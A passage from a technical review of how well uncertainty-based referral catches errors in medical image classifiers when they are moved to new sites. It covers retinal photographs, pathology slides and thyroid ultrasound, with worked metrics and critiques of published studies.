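| 2 | Diseased | 0.01 | Wrong | Retained |
| 8 | Healthy | 0.60 | Wrong | Referred |
| 42 | Diseased | 0.70 | Right | Referred |

Before referral, the model classifies 90 of the 100 images correctly. Of the 46 diseased images, 44 score higher than every healthy one and two score lower than every healthy one, so AUC is 44 ÷ 46, or 95.7%. After referral, the model classifies 48 of the 50 retained images correctly, so accuracy rises to 96%. But only four diseased images remain, including the two low-scoring ones, which the model misclassifies, so AUC falls to 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

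Referral worked fairly well in this example, catching eight of the ten errors. AUC fell because referral sent most of the correctly detected patients to the expert, so the two missed patients made up half of the diseased patients who remained. A fall in retained AUC therefore does not prove that referral misses errors. It does mean that the model's score is poor at separating ill patients from healthy ones among those the model handles alone.

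Gains in accuracy can also mislead if they come mostly from healthy images, as in the endoscopy test. For a screening programme, the number of diseased patients who are misclassified and not referred matters more than either measure, but neither table includes it.

When half the images in the Indian data were referred, the deep ensemble's AUC fell by three points while its accuracy rose by almost five, as in the example. Monte Carlo dropout did badly on both measures, with AUC down 6.6 points and accuracy up only 1.3.

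### Greater certainty on Indian images

Band and colleagues tested whether the models were less certain about photographs from another country by using predictive entropy to tell Indian images from American ones. The AUROC they report (the same quantity as AUC, applied to a different task) is the chance that a randomly chosen Indian image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen American one. At 50%, entropy would not distinguish the two countries.

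Ten of the twelve methods in the benchmark scored below 50%. Monte Carlo dropout and the ordinary network both scored 37.6%, and the deep ensemble scored 41.7%. The dropout network was therefore more certain about the Indian image in about 62% of random pairs of one American and one Indian image, even though it made more errors on Indian images overall.

A hospital in India that kept a threshold set on American images would probably therefore have referred a smaller share of its patients than the American clinic did, as in the last row of the invented 1,000-image example.

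Mean-field inference scored 51.2% and its ensemble 52.4%, so their entropy hardly distinguished the two countries. Yet they were among the best methods for referral in India, because referral depended on how they ranked the images there against each other.

### Was referral no better than random?

Band and colleagues write that most methods failed in the country test, because performance declined as more cases were referred, "indicating that the quality of uncertainty estimates is no better than random referral." This is fair for AUC and, if anything, understates the problem, since random referral would have left AUC unchanged on average. However, all twelve methods had higher accuracy on the retained images when half the Indian images were referred than when none were.

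Applying the formula for retained errors to the published averages gives the following shares of errors caught, which are easier to compare with random referral.

| Share of errors caught | US, 50% referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Ordinary network | 82% | 55% | 68% |
| Deep ensemble | 86% | 70% | 76% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86% | 55% | 73% |
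| Dropout ensemble | 87% | 52% | 70% |
| Mean-field inference | 81% | 75% | 86% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 81% | 76% | 86% |

"No better than random" is about right for the dropout ensemble. It gained 0.4 percentage points in accuracy, while accuracy on a random half of the 2,929 images would typically differ from accuracy on all of them by about 0.6 points. The ordinary network and single dropout gained 1.4 and 1.3 points, slightly more than chance would usually produce but of little use to a clinic that sends half its patients to a specialist. The deep ensemble clearly beat random selection when half the images were referred, and mean-field inference kept most of the advantage it had in the country where it was trained.

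Function-space variational inference, which defines its prior over functions instead of weights, caught about 63% of the errors in India when half the images were referred. This was more than dropout caught, but the method's AUC still fell from 94.1% to 77.2% when 70% of the images were referred.

Calibration would not have shown which method to trust. On the Indian images, mean-field inference had a higher calibration error than Monte Carlo dropout (0.13 against 0.09) but caught more of the errors (75% against 55%).

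It is unclear why mean-field inference did so well. Band and colleagues did not test an explanation, and the earlier study by Filos and colleagues had found that the same method deteriorated on the same Indian collection, while the dropout ensemble held up. The two studies differ in network size, image preparation and choice of training settings. These conflicting results are a reason not to recommend any of these methods for use abroad based on one experiment.

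### Severe disease that the models had not seen

A second RETINA test changed the severity of the disease but not the country. Band and colleagues trained models on 33,545 American images with at most moderate retinopathy, then tested them on 3,524 images with severe or proliferative disease, the two highest grades. Every test image shows disease, so accuracy is the share of images in which the model detects it, and AUC does not apply.

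Here referral worked well for Monte Carlo dropout. Accuracy rose from 86.4% without referral to 99.5% with half the images referred and 100% with 70% referred. Of the roughly 480 patients it missed without referral, only about nine were in the half it retained. At the same referral rates, the ordinary network's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 93.2% and 98.6%, and the deep ensemble's from 74.5% to 89.8% and 97.0%. Mean-field inference, the more reliable method in India, did worse than the ordinary network at each of these rates.

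The severity test is easier in one respect, because many signs of severe retinopathy are stronger versions of signs in the moderate cases the models were trained on. The hardest images are therefore likely to be those with faint signs, where high uncertainty is appropriate. A noisy photograph from an unfamiliar camera, however, may not resemble any of the images that were difficult in training.

This test also provides the clearest evidence in the benchmark that a method can be good at recognizing unfamiliar images but poor at finding errors. An ensemble based on radial variational inference, a variant of the mean-field method that samples weights differently, was the best at telling severe cases from the familiar grades, with an AUROC of 79.7%. It was also one of the two worst methods for referral. Its accuracy rose only from 54.4% to 60.6% with 70% of the severe cases referred, although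 the results varied a lot between runs. Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 34.9%, so it usually assigned lower uncertainty to severe cases than to familiar ones.

Because the model was more certain about severe cases, the near-perfect figures may not hold in a clinic. Band and colleagues ranked the severe cases only against one another and referred the most uncertain half. A clinic ranks all its patients together, so if it referred the most uncertain half, it would probably refer fewer than half of the severe cases. Some patients whose disease the model missed might then not be referred.

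### Possible causes of the failure in India

The two collections have different mixes of grades, and this alone might have explained the change in referral performance. To check this, Band and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random from the Indian test set so that each grade had the same share as in the American data. AUC without referral went up further. Retained AUC improved slightly, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than in the American data, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

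The mix of grades is therefore not the main cause. Band and colleagues suggest differences in equipment or patients as the explanation. Their check does not show which of the two is responsible, or whether Indian and American graders would have given the same photograph the same grade. Because the Indian test set has only 2,929 images, many of the 10,000 must have been repeats, so the larger number does not make the check more precise.

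Another experiment suggests that the way the software prepares the images affects performance. The standard procedure, borrowed from the winner of the Kaggle competition, subtracts the local average colour from each part of the retinal image. The software computes this average with a Gaussian blur, whose width the developer chooses. The table shows the AUC of the deep ensemble for three widths.

| Width of the blur | US, 0% referred | US, 70% referred | India, 0% referred | India, 70% referred |
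|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels (default) | 90.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 67.4% |
| 15 pixels | 89.2% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 82.2% |
| 30 pixels | 88.8% | 96.4% | 91.8% | 51.1% |

Going from 10 to 15 pixels barely changed AUC in India without referral, but raised it by almost 15 points with 70% referred. With 30 pixels, referral looked best at the home site and worst in India. A routine software setting can therefore matter as much as the choice between Bayesian methods, and results from the home site may favor the wrong value. For the dropout ensemble, however, AUC in India at 70% referral was lower with 15 pixels than with 10.

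### Tuning with some Indian images

A hospital may have a few labelled images of its own before it installs a model. Band and colleagues simulated this with 733 Indian images kept out of the test set. They still trained the networks only on American images, but now chose settings such as the learning rate and regularization strength by how well referral worked on a balanced mix of American and Indian validation images.

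The summary measure was the area under the curve of retained accuracy, which is the average accuracy over all referral rates. On the Indian test images, it rose for eight of the twelve methods. It went from 88.9% to 90.8% for Monte Carlo dropout and from 90.9% to 94.3% for the function-space ensemble. The radial ensemble improved most, from 80.8% to 94.6%. The deep ensemble and single mean-field inference got slightly worse.

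Some of this improvement came from a change in the selection criterion rather than from the Indian images. The first round of tuning selected settings by AUC, and the second by retained accuracy. The radial ensemble's accuracy on American images without referral also rose from 74.2% to 87.2%, though its AUC there stayed at about 85%. Selecting by AUC had evidently led to settings with poor accuracy even on American images. An experiment that chose settings by retained accuracy on American images alone would have separated the two effects.

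The gain in India could also come with a loss in the United States. For the function-space ensemble, the area under the curve of retained AUC rose from 83.2% to 93.8% on the Indian images but fell from 92.6% to 88.5% on the American ones. A hospital in India would accept that trade-off, but a developer who wants one model for both countries would have to choose which country's results to favor.

### Finland and France compared with India

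Results from one pair of countries can't show whether referral fails abroad in general or only on the APTOS images, but Jaskari and colleagues tested more combinations. They trained one set of models on the American images and another on images from routine care in a Finnish hospital district, then tested both sets on images from four countries. The French images came from Messidor-2, an enlarged version of the collection Leibig and colleagues used. The table gives AUC without referral and with half the images referred.

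| Test images | Dropout, trained in US | Mean-field, trained in US | Dropout, trained in Finland | Mean-field, trained in Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95.7% → 98.4% | 94.8% → 97.6% | 88.2% → 90.4% | 86.2% → 87.7% |
| Finland | 94.4% → 97.3% | 93.4% → 96.8% | 96.9% → 98.6% | 96.6% → 96.9% |
| France | 96.9% → 99.7% | 96.7% → 99.4% | 94.8% → 99.2% | 92.4% → 97.9% |
| India | 95.2% → 86.2% | 95.6% → 85.2% | 85.6% → 80.7% | 78.0% → 71.0% |

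For models trained on American images, referral raised AUC in Finland and France and lowered it in India with all ten methods in the study. A change of country, with its different cameras and patients, therefore does not by itself make referral fail. The direction of transfer also matters. Referral helped Finnish-trained models less on American images than it helped American-trained models on Finnish images, and with three of the ten methods, including the deep ensemble, it lowered the Finnish-trained models' AUC.

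The decline in India thus appears in two independent sets of experiments, but mean-field inference has an advantage in only one of them. In RETINA, the AUC of mean-field inference on Indian images rose from 91.4% to 93.8% when half of them were referred. In the Finnish study, the AUC of its American-trained version fell by more than ten points, slightly more than dropout's, and ensembling mean-field networks did not prevent the fall.

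Jaskari and colleagues report AUC for this task but not accuracy, so their results do not show how many errors referral caught in India. Part of the decline could have occurred because referral removed patients whose disease had been correctly detected, as in the example with 100 images. The contrast with Finland and France is still informative because the researchers used the same models and measure throughout.

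In this study, referral raised the ordinary network's AUC on the American, Finnish and French images about as much as it raised the AUC of several Bayesian methods, whereas the studies of 2017 and 2019 had found the ordinary network clearly inferior. Jaskari and colleagues think the likely reason is their strong regularization, which keeps the weights small. If they are right, more careful ordinary training may provide some of the benefit that earlier studies credited to Bayesian methods.

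Jaskari and colleagues also tried to predict all five grades, as clinicians increasingly do. They measured success by quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement score that penalizes a mistake by the square of its distance from the correct grade. Predictive entropy does not depend on that distance. A prediction split evenly between no disease and the most severe grade has the same entropy as one split evenly between no disease and mild disease, although a mistake would be far worse in the first case. Referral by entropy improved agreement on the public collections but not on the Finnish hospital images. They therefore derived a new score from the expected penalty, which improved referral on both the American and the Finnish images when the models came from the same source. A score that works for a yes-or-no diagnosis may therefore fail for grading at the same hospital.

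### Larger and newer models

All these networks are small by current standards, and pretraining on much larger image collections may give better uncertainty estimates. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, built models with up to a billion weights and tested them on 40 datasets, including both RETINA tests. They included RETINA as an example of difficult transfer because retinal images look so different from the web photographs used in pretraining. They report that the models greatly improved on earlier results across their reliability tests, which range from calibration to learning from a few examples. This overall improvement does not by itself show that referral works on retinal images from India.

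Tran and colleagues reported accuracy at different referral rates, as RETINA does, but also oracle collaborative accuracy, which counts every referred case as correct. This measure equals one minus the generalized risk of Traub and colleagues. It describes the whole service reasonably well if the experts make no mistakes, but it rises even when referral is random. For Monte Carlo dropout in India, referring a random half of the images would raise it from 86.8% to 93.4%, while referring the most uncertain half raises it to just over 94%. A reader who saw only the seven-point rise could easily credit the uncertainty score, although random referral would produce most of it.

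*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares image encoders, models that match images with text, and multimodal language models on ten public datasets from several regions. The tasks are to detect any diabetic retinopathy, retinopathy that needs a specialist, and optic nerve damage from glaucoma. The comparison covers 532 combinations of model, dataset, task and method.

General-purpose image encoders, combined with a simple classifier trained on retinal images, unexpectedly outperformed encoders pretrained on eye images, with an average AUC of 82.8% compared with 66.7%. The gap was largest, at 16.2 points, on mBRSET, a Brazilian dataset and the only one in the benchmark with images taken on a mobile phone. Restrepo and colleagues suggest that the eye-specific encoders perform less well on images from unusual cameras, though they note that this dataset also differs in its patients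 and labels.

Restrepo and colleagues also adapted multimodal language models to two Brazilian datasets and tested them on the others. Adaptation helped on the dataset used for training, but its effect on other datasets was uneven, particularly for calibration. Across the whole benchmark, average calibration error was 0.19 for medical language models and 0.39 for general ones. These numbers depend partly on how the researchers obtained a probability from each language model. They used the probability that its answer began with "yes".

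FOCUS measures calibration, differences between patient groups and sensitivity to image quality, but not referral. Its "ranking performance" is how well the models rank diseased images above healthy ones, which doesn't guarantee good referral. RETINA's dropout network ranked images with an AUC of 94% in India, yet its referral was barely better than random. Referral could be measured in FOCUS without further training, because every model already produces a score for each labelled image. Those scores can be used to calculate, for each site, the error rate on the images a model would keep rather than refer.

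## Tissue-slide classifiers tested in other hospitals

A tissue slide, unlike a retinal photograph, needs several steps of preparation before imaging, and every pathology laboratory does them slightly differently. Technicians fix the tissue, usually in formalin, to stop it from decaying. They embed it in wax, cut it into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and stain these with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which colours most other structures pink. A slide scanner then produces the digital image.

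Each step in preparing and scanning a slide can change how the same tissue looks. Slow or incomplete fixation damages the fine detail of the cells. A thicker section takes up more stain and shows more overlapping cells. Colours depend on the staining recipe and the age of the solutions, and scanners differ in colour and sharpness. These are all acquisition shifts. Hospitals can also differ in their patients and the types of cancer they see.

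### Patches and whole slides

A digitized slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for an ordinary network to process at once, so the software cuts it into small square patches, also called tiles, and the network classifies each one. Some studies count errors per patch, while others combine the patch results into one answer per slide or per patient, which is what a clinic needs.

Results for patches may not carry over to slides. If a model wrongly reports cancer in 1% of healthy patches, a healthy slide with 1,000 patches will have about ten false alarms. If a single positive patch makes the whole slide positive, nearly every healthy slide will be wrongly labelled positive, although the model is right on 99% of the patches. But if the task is to decide which of two cancers a slide contains, and the software averages over all 1,000 patches, ten wrong ones hardly change the result.

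The workload also depends on whether patches or whole slides are referred. Referring the most uncertain 20% of patches saves little work if they are scattered over all the slides, because the pathologist still has to open every slide.

### From Dutch to Swedish lymph nodes

Many of the experiments use lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, in which pathologists look for metastases, tumours that have spread from the breast. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Thagaard and colleagues (2020) trained a model for this task and tested it on data increasingly different from its training data. They started with data from the same hospital, then used breast cancer data from another hospital, then colorectal cancer, and finally squamous cell carcinoma of the head and neck.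 Deep ensembles did considerably better than Monte Carlo dropout on most criteria. On squamous cell carcinoma, the best method was mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when the hospital changes. They trained five small convolutional networks on patches from Camelyon16, a public collection of 399 slides from two Dutch medical centres. They tested the networks on 40,940 other Dutch patches and 39,354 patches from a Swedish hospital that used partly different scanners. Half the patches in each training epoch and each test set showed tumour, a much larger share than on most real slides.

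The AUC for detecting tumour fell only slightly with the change of hospital, from 0.975 to 0.968. With a probability threshold of 0.5 for calling a patch cancerous, accuracy was 91.4% on the Dutch patches and 91.8% on the Swedish ones. Like the French images in the 2017 retinal study, the Swedish patches therefore did not test how well referral works when a model makes more errors.

The team compared the softmax confidence of a single network with three methods of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of five networks, 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout, and 50 passes with test-time augmentation. Test-time augmentation feeds the network many altered copies of an image, such as flipped, rotated or recoloured versions, and measures how much its answers vary. It does not require access to the network's internals, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

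The measure was again an AUC, here the chance that a wrongly classified patch has higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one. The table gives it for the ensemble and for softmax confidence. The ensemble's uncertainty score depends on how close its average probability is to 0.5. The table also lists results for the Swedish patches separately for the two main types of breast cancer, ductal and lobular.

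| Test patches | Accuracy | Error-detection AUC, ensemble | Error-detection AUC, softmax | Errors caught at 20% referral (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 91.4% | 0.818 | 0.798 | 62% |
| Swedish, all | 91.8% | 0.791 | 0.779 | 57% |
| Swedish, ductal | 93.9% | 0.842 | 0.829 | 68% |
| Swedish, lobular | 82.3% | 0.678 | 0.663 | 37% |

The last column is a rough conversion of the ensemble's AUC. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

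The ranking got slightly worse in Sweden, and the ensemble improved little on softmax confidence in either country. Test-time augmentation fell between the ensemble and softmax confidence. Dropout did much worse, with an AUC of about 0.62 in both countries. This is odd because the average of many dropout passes is usually close to the network's ordinary prediction, so the low AUC may be due more to this implementation than to the method.

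### The claim that uncertainty caught 70 to 90% of errors

The tables report AUCs, not the share of errors caught at any threshold or referral rate. The ensemble's AUCs range from about 0.7 to 0.9, and the abstract appears to treat these as shares of errors when it states that uncertainty estimates detected "between 70 and 90% of the mispredictions."

An AUC of 0.79 does not measure how many cases a pathologist must read. Under the same bell-curve assumption, catching 70% of the errors on the Swedish patches would require referring about 30% of all patches, and catching 90% about 58%.

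The conclusion by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues that predictive entropy did not transfer well to Sweden also needs caution. With the ensemble, they reported an AUC there of 0.766 for entropy, below that of softmax confidence, and 0.791 for their own score, above it. Their score is based on the distance of the average probability from 0.5. With two classes, it ranks patches in exactly the same order as entropy, because both fall as the average probability moves away from 0.5. The two AUCs should therefore be identical, as they are on the Dutch patches. The difference in Sweden points to an error or an unexplained difference in the calculation, so it is not a reason to prefer one score over the other.

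### A less common type of cancer

The AUC for detecting tumour fell more than ten times as much between ductal and lobular patches as it did between hospitals in the Netherlands and Sweden. It was 0.982 on ductal patches. On lobular patches it was 0.899 according to two of the paper's tables and 0.889 according to its text. Roughly 70% of breast cancers are ductal and 10% are lobular. Lobular tumours spread through tissue in less obvious patterns, which pathologists also find difficult.

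Both test sets contain the same 3,480 healthy patches from the same Swedish hospital, and each adds 3,480 patches of one tumour type. The model made about 800 more errors on the lobular set. Since the healthy patches are identical, the additional errors are all missed tumour patches, equal to about 23% of the lobular tumour patches.

Uncertainty was also worse at finding these errors. The table's estimates suggest that referring 20% of the patches would reduce the error rate on the rest to about 2.5% for the ductal set but only to about 14% for the lobular set. Lowering the cut-off for calling a patch cancerous from 0.5 to 0.1 did not solve the problem. Accuracy on the lobular set rose from 82.3% to 85.4%, but the ensemble's AUC for finding the remaining errors fell from 0.678 to 0.593, not far above chance.

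A likely explanation is that a network trained mostly on ductal tumours has learned to detect their features. When these are absent, it can classify a patch as healthy with high confidence, and other networks trained the same way will give the same result. The evidence is limited, though, because the lobular patches come from only 14 slides with cancer. The Dutch training data also do not record cancer type, so the researchers had to assume that lobular tumours were rare in those data.

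### Lung cancer with thresholds fixed in advance

The most favourable results come from Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*. They used 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American public collection, to train a model to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer that require different treatment, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They objected that earlier studies had chosen their thresholds after seeing the uncertainty scores of the test data, so they set their own using only the training slides.

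Their method filters twice, first the tiles and then the slides:

1. The network classifies each tile 30 times with dropout switched on. The mean is the tile's prediction, and the standard deviation is its uncertainty.
2. The software discards tiles whose uncertainty exceeds a tile threshold.
3. It averages the predictions and the uncertainties of the remaining tiles, which gives one prediction and one uncertainty score per slide.
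4. It withholds its answer if the slide's uncertainty exceeds a slide threshold. A pathologist could then review the case.

To set the thresholds, the team treated uncertainty as a test for wrong answers and maximized Youden's index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here sensitivity is the share of wrong answers above the threshold, and specificity is the share of right answers below it. The team repeated this on five subsets of the training data, then used the lowest of the five tile thresholds and the highest of the five slide thresholds, which makes the method strict about tiles and lenient about slides.

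The researchers then applied the model and thresholds unchanged to slides from 416 patients in CPTAC, a collection from several institutions, and 186 patients from the Mayo Clinic. They also tested the model on slides of cancers from other organs, such as the breast, colon and cervix.

| Test data | Accuracy of ordinary model, all cases | Accuracy on retained cases | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
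| CPTAC, lung | 85.3% | 97.5% | 66–100% |
| Mayo Clinic, lung | 94.1% | 100% | 71–95% |
| Squamous cancers, other organs | 98.6% | 99.8% | 66.0% |
| Adenocarcinomas, other organs | 76.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% |

For the lung cancers, the range for the share retained covers models trained on different amounts of data, while the accuracies are for models trained on all 941 slides.

Referral greatly reduced the number of errors. The ordinary model misclassified about 61 of the 416 CPTAC patients. With referral, at most about ten of the retained patients were misclassified. Among the 2,456 adenocarcinomas from other organs, errors fell from about 582 to 70, whereas referring the same share at random would have left about 346. The slide threshold also separated easy from hard patients. In CPTAC, the AUC was 0.99 on retained patients, while even the best model reached only 0.75 on those it set aside.

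The perfect score at the Mayo Clinic is based on somewhere between 132 and 176 retained patients, and a true error rate of about 2% could still produce no errors in a group of that size. The Mayo slides were also not a hard test, since the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.98 on them, compared with 0.96 in cross-validation on the training collection.

Only part of the improvement comes from referral. The figures for all cases come from a separate model that does not estimate uncertainty and averages over every tile on the slide. Both models were trained only on tiles from regions that pathologists had marked as tumour, but in the outside hospitals they were tested on all the tissue on a slide, including healthy lung. Two pathologists examined 36 uncertain tiles that lay far from the boundary between the two cancers and found that all were benign. Discarding such tiles would make a slide's classification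 more accurate even if no patient were referred. The published accuracies do not separate this effect from the effect of withholding whole slides.

The model also received 4,015 slides of cancers other than adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, so any diagnosis it gave for them was wrong. The threshold excluded 78.5% of these slides, but the model confidently diagnosed the other 862 as one of the two cancers. Referral also brought no benefit in cross-validation when one lung cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data. Even the largest of those experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer for training and setting thresholds, so the cause may be the small number of slides rather than the imbalance.

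### Foundation models that learn from each other

Most current work starts from pathology foundation models, large networks that learn general features from millions of unlabelled patches. Developers usually keep the network frozen and train only a small classifier on top of it. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues, 2026) combines five of these models in a system called DICE. Each model has its own classifier, which weights a slide's patches by importance and gives one prediction for the slide. DICE averages the five predictions and uses predictive entropy as its uncertainty score.

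Unlike an ordinary ensemble, DICE trains the five classifiers together and penalizes each one for deviating from the others:

loss of classifier k = error on the correct label + average of KL(p_j ‖ p_k) over the other classifiers j

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that the epistemic part of the entropy is at most (K − 1) ÷ K² times the sum of these penalties, where K is the number of classifiers. For five classifiers, the factor is 0.16.

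The researchers describe this as reducing epistemic uncertainty, but their proof covers only measured disagreement, and classifiers can learn to agree without learning anything new about the disease. They also warn that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimates. DICE may still be protected because its five foundation models differ in architecture, training data and training method, and so may respond differently to an unfamiliar slide.

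The team trained DICE on slides from CAMELYON16 and tested it on CAMELYON17, which extends CAMELYON16 to more hospitals, and then did the reverse. They used Cliff's delta to measure how well entropy separated wrong answers from right ones. Across all pairs of one wrong and one right answer, this is the share in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy minus the share in which the right answer does. The best result from CAMELYON16 to CAMELYON17 was 0.66, meaning the wrong answer had the higher entropy in about 83% of pairs. It came from a simpler version of DICE that aligns the classifiers' answers but not their internal features. Both versions did better than dropout and an ordinary ensemble in both directions.

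This result is encouraging, particularly because it concerns whole slides, but Tchokponhoue and colleagues did not report accuracy on retained slides after the change of cohort. It is also unclear whether the gain came from mutual learning or from the variety of models, because DICE used five foundation models while the ordinary ensemble used five classifiers on a single one. An ensemble of separately trained classifiers on the same five models would have shown which. The team built one but left it out of the uncertainty tests.

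A further experiment set the referral threshold on validation slides and applied it to test slides from the same collection. On CAMELYON17, only the two versions of DICE still improved on the test slides. The other methods gained nothing there from thresholds that had helped on the validation slides, so a threshold can fail even without a planned change of hospital.

### Referral that lowers accuracy

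In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) report a case in which referral did worse than random. They used Camelyon17, the dataset on which Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap to ideal referral. Following a design by Mehrtens and colleagues (2023), they trained on patches from three hospitals with scanners made by 3DHistech and tested on patches from two other hospitals, one with a Philips scanner and one with a Hamamatsu scanner.

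A credal method gives a range of probabilities for each class instead of a single probability. Wang and colleagues' method, CreDRO, sets each range from the lowest and highest probabilities that the members of an ensemble give. Its uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within these ranges.

CreDRO also trains each ensemble member on a different share of each training batch. In an ensemble of five with the default setting, one member learns from all the images, and the others learn only from the 50%, 62.5%, 75% or 87.5% with the largest errors. The idea is that these high-error images may belong to groups that are rare in the training data but common at a new hospital, so members that focus on them to different degrees should disagree more usefully than members that differ only in their random start.

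On patches from the two new hospitals, CreDRO had the best curve of accuracy against referral rate. An earlier method, credal deep ensembles, became less accurate on the retained patches as more were referred, so its ratio in the formula for retained errors was above 1. The results appear only as curves for one dataset, so they do not show how credal deep ensembles would perform on other datasets.

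Wang and colleagues do not establish why the earlier method failed. That method trains each network in the ensemble to output a lower and an upper probability directly, with the same emphasis on hard images for every network. They argue that the networks therefore disagree mainly because they start from different random weights. But this is also true of an ordinary ensemble, so it cannot fully explain the failure.

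The uncertainty score itself offers another way for referral to go wrong, as an invented example with two patches shows. Entropy is in bits.

| Range for tumour probability | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The patch in the first row has a predicted tumour probability close to 50%, but the range is narrow, so its score is almost zero. For the other patch, every probability in the range clearly indicates tumour, yet its score is much higher. The system would therefore refer the clear case first and classify the uncertain one itself. This can happen with any score that measures only epistemic uncertainty. CreDRO uses the same score and still did well, so the score alone does not explain the failure either.

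### Calibration across five hospitals

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight foundation models on all 20 pairings of a training hospital with a different test hospital in Camelyon17. The hospitals differ in scanner, staining and patients, but the task and the definition of tumour stay the same. Koyun sampled 20,000 patches per hospital, half with tumour, and trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen features.

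The newer pathology models lost very little performance between hospitals. Averaged over the hospital pairs, the AUC for detecting tumour at the new hospital ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general model trained on web images and captions, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model that is also one of the five in DICE. A model at the top of this range makes few errors on patches like these, so there are few that referral could catch.

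Koyun measured calibration, not referral. Training on more labelled patches from one hospital usually improved calibration at the new hospital too, and worsened it in only 10 of 160 combinations of model and hospital pair. When the task changed along with the data, for example when a classifier trained on two kinds of colon polyp had to detect tumour in lymph nodes, the AUC was close to 0.5 and more training labels worsened calibration in 28 of 32 combinations. Temperature scaling fitted on the source data increased the calibration error in 61% of these tests, compared with 16% of the tests between hospitals.

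These patterns may depend on the linear classifier, because Koyun found that changing the strength of its regularization could completely change the models' calibration ranking. A model can also be well calibrated but classify poorly. With 1% of the labels for a seven-class set of breast tissue images, CLIP was the best calibrated of the eight models after temperature scaling, but it had the lowest AUC and put 92% of the test images in one class.

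### Why the studies disagree

A larger drop in accuracy leaves more errors for referral to catch, but it does not determine whether referral catches them. Uncertainty was useful for the ordinary lung model, which was wrong on 14.7% of CPTAC patients, but nearly useless for the lymph-node model, which was wrong on 17.7% of patches in the lobular set.

The kind of error seems to matter more. Some lung tumours have features that are hard to assign to either cancer, so pathologists use additional stains to classify them. The model's probabilities for slides of these tumours are likely to be intermediate and to vary between dropout passes. Dolezal and colleagues tested this with artificial images halfway between the two cancers. Models trained with these images, which were labelled at random, gave a confident answer on fewer than 1% of the slides made from such images. A missed lobular tumour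 is a different kind of error, because the model's probabilities are not split between two diagnoses.

This also explains why a change of hospital can be milder than a change of disease. New stain colours may not alter the shape and arrangement of the cells, and developers can prepare a network for them by varying the colours during training, as Pocevičiūtė and colleagues did. But recolouring ductal tumours does not teach a network what lobular ones look like. The 862 confident diagnoses on unrelated cancers are a more extreme case of the same problem, because the model had no correct answer to choose.

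The lung results are also favourable partly because they are for whole slides. CPTAC slides had a median of 1,181 tiles. Averaging over many tiles cancels errors that vary from tile to tile, but not errors that all the tiles share, such as those caused by an unfamiliar tumour type. Averaging would also work less well for lymph nodes, where a small metastasis may occupy only a few patches. The lung results are therefore not evidence that referral would find small metastases. The lymph-node results are for patches, so they do not show how many patients a hospital would misdiagnose.

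Most of these studies rank the test cases only against each other, so they would not show whether a new scanner changes the number of cases above a fixed threshold. This is a practical concern because Koyun found that calibration error varied about twice as much with the choice of test hospital as with the choice of training hospital. Dolezal and colleagues addressed this risk by fixing their thresholds in advance, so their success is more relevant to a clinic than an equally good ranking result. The share of patients their models retained still varied with the hospital and the amount of training data, so a new hospital could not have known beforehand how many slides its pathologists would have to read.

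## X-ray, mammography, ultrasound and skin-image classifiers tested at other sites

Dolezal and colleagues fixed their thresholds before testing on slides from outside hospitals, and referral still removed most of the errors. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) also fixed theirs in advance in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, but their result was much worse.

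### Thyroid nodules on ultrasound

Thyroid nodules are lumps in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. Most are benign, and doctors use ultrasound to decide which ones need a fine-needle biopsy. Sadib and colleagues developed their model on TN5000, a public collection of 5,000 images, 71.5% of which show malignant nodules. They then applied it unchanged to 614 images from another collection, TN3K. Of these 614 images, 38.4% show malignant nodules.

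The model is an ensemble of five networks, and its uncertainty score is their mutual information, so it measures only disagreement. Referral has two stages:

1. An image goes to a radiologist if the mutual information exceeds a threshold. The developers set this threshold to let through a chosen share of home images, such as 80%.
2. Among the remaining images, a low probability of cancer leads to a suggestion of no biopsy and a high one to a recommendation of biopsy. Images in between also go to the radiologist.

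The team chose the two probability cut-offs using 400 images from the home site, aiming for at least 98% of no-biopsy suggestions and at least 95% of biopsy recommendations to be correct. The error rates below come from the published counts. An error is a biopsy recommendation for a benign nodule or a no-biopsy suggestion for a malignant one.

| Test images and setting | Error before referral | Share referred | Error on retained images | Relative change in error |
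|---|---|---|---|---|
| TN5000 (home), 80% | 11.2% | 31.1% | 4.7% | −58% |
| TN3K, 80% | 33.2% | 63.0% | 36.6% | +10% |
| TN3K, 50% | 33.2% | 83.7% | 22.0% | −34% |

The team originally chose the 50% setting for TN3K, while the 80% setting allows a like-for-like comparison with the home data. At 80%, the model retained 227 TN3K images and got 83 of them wrong. Random referral would have left about 75 errors, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

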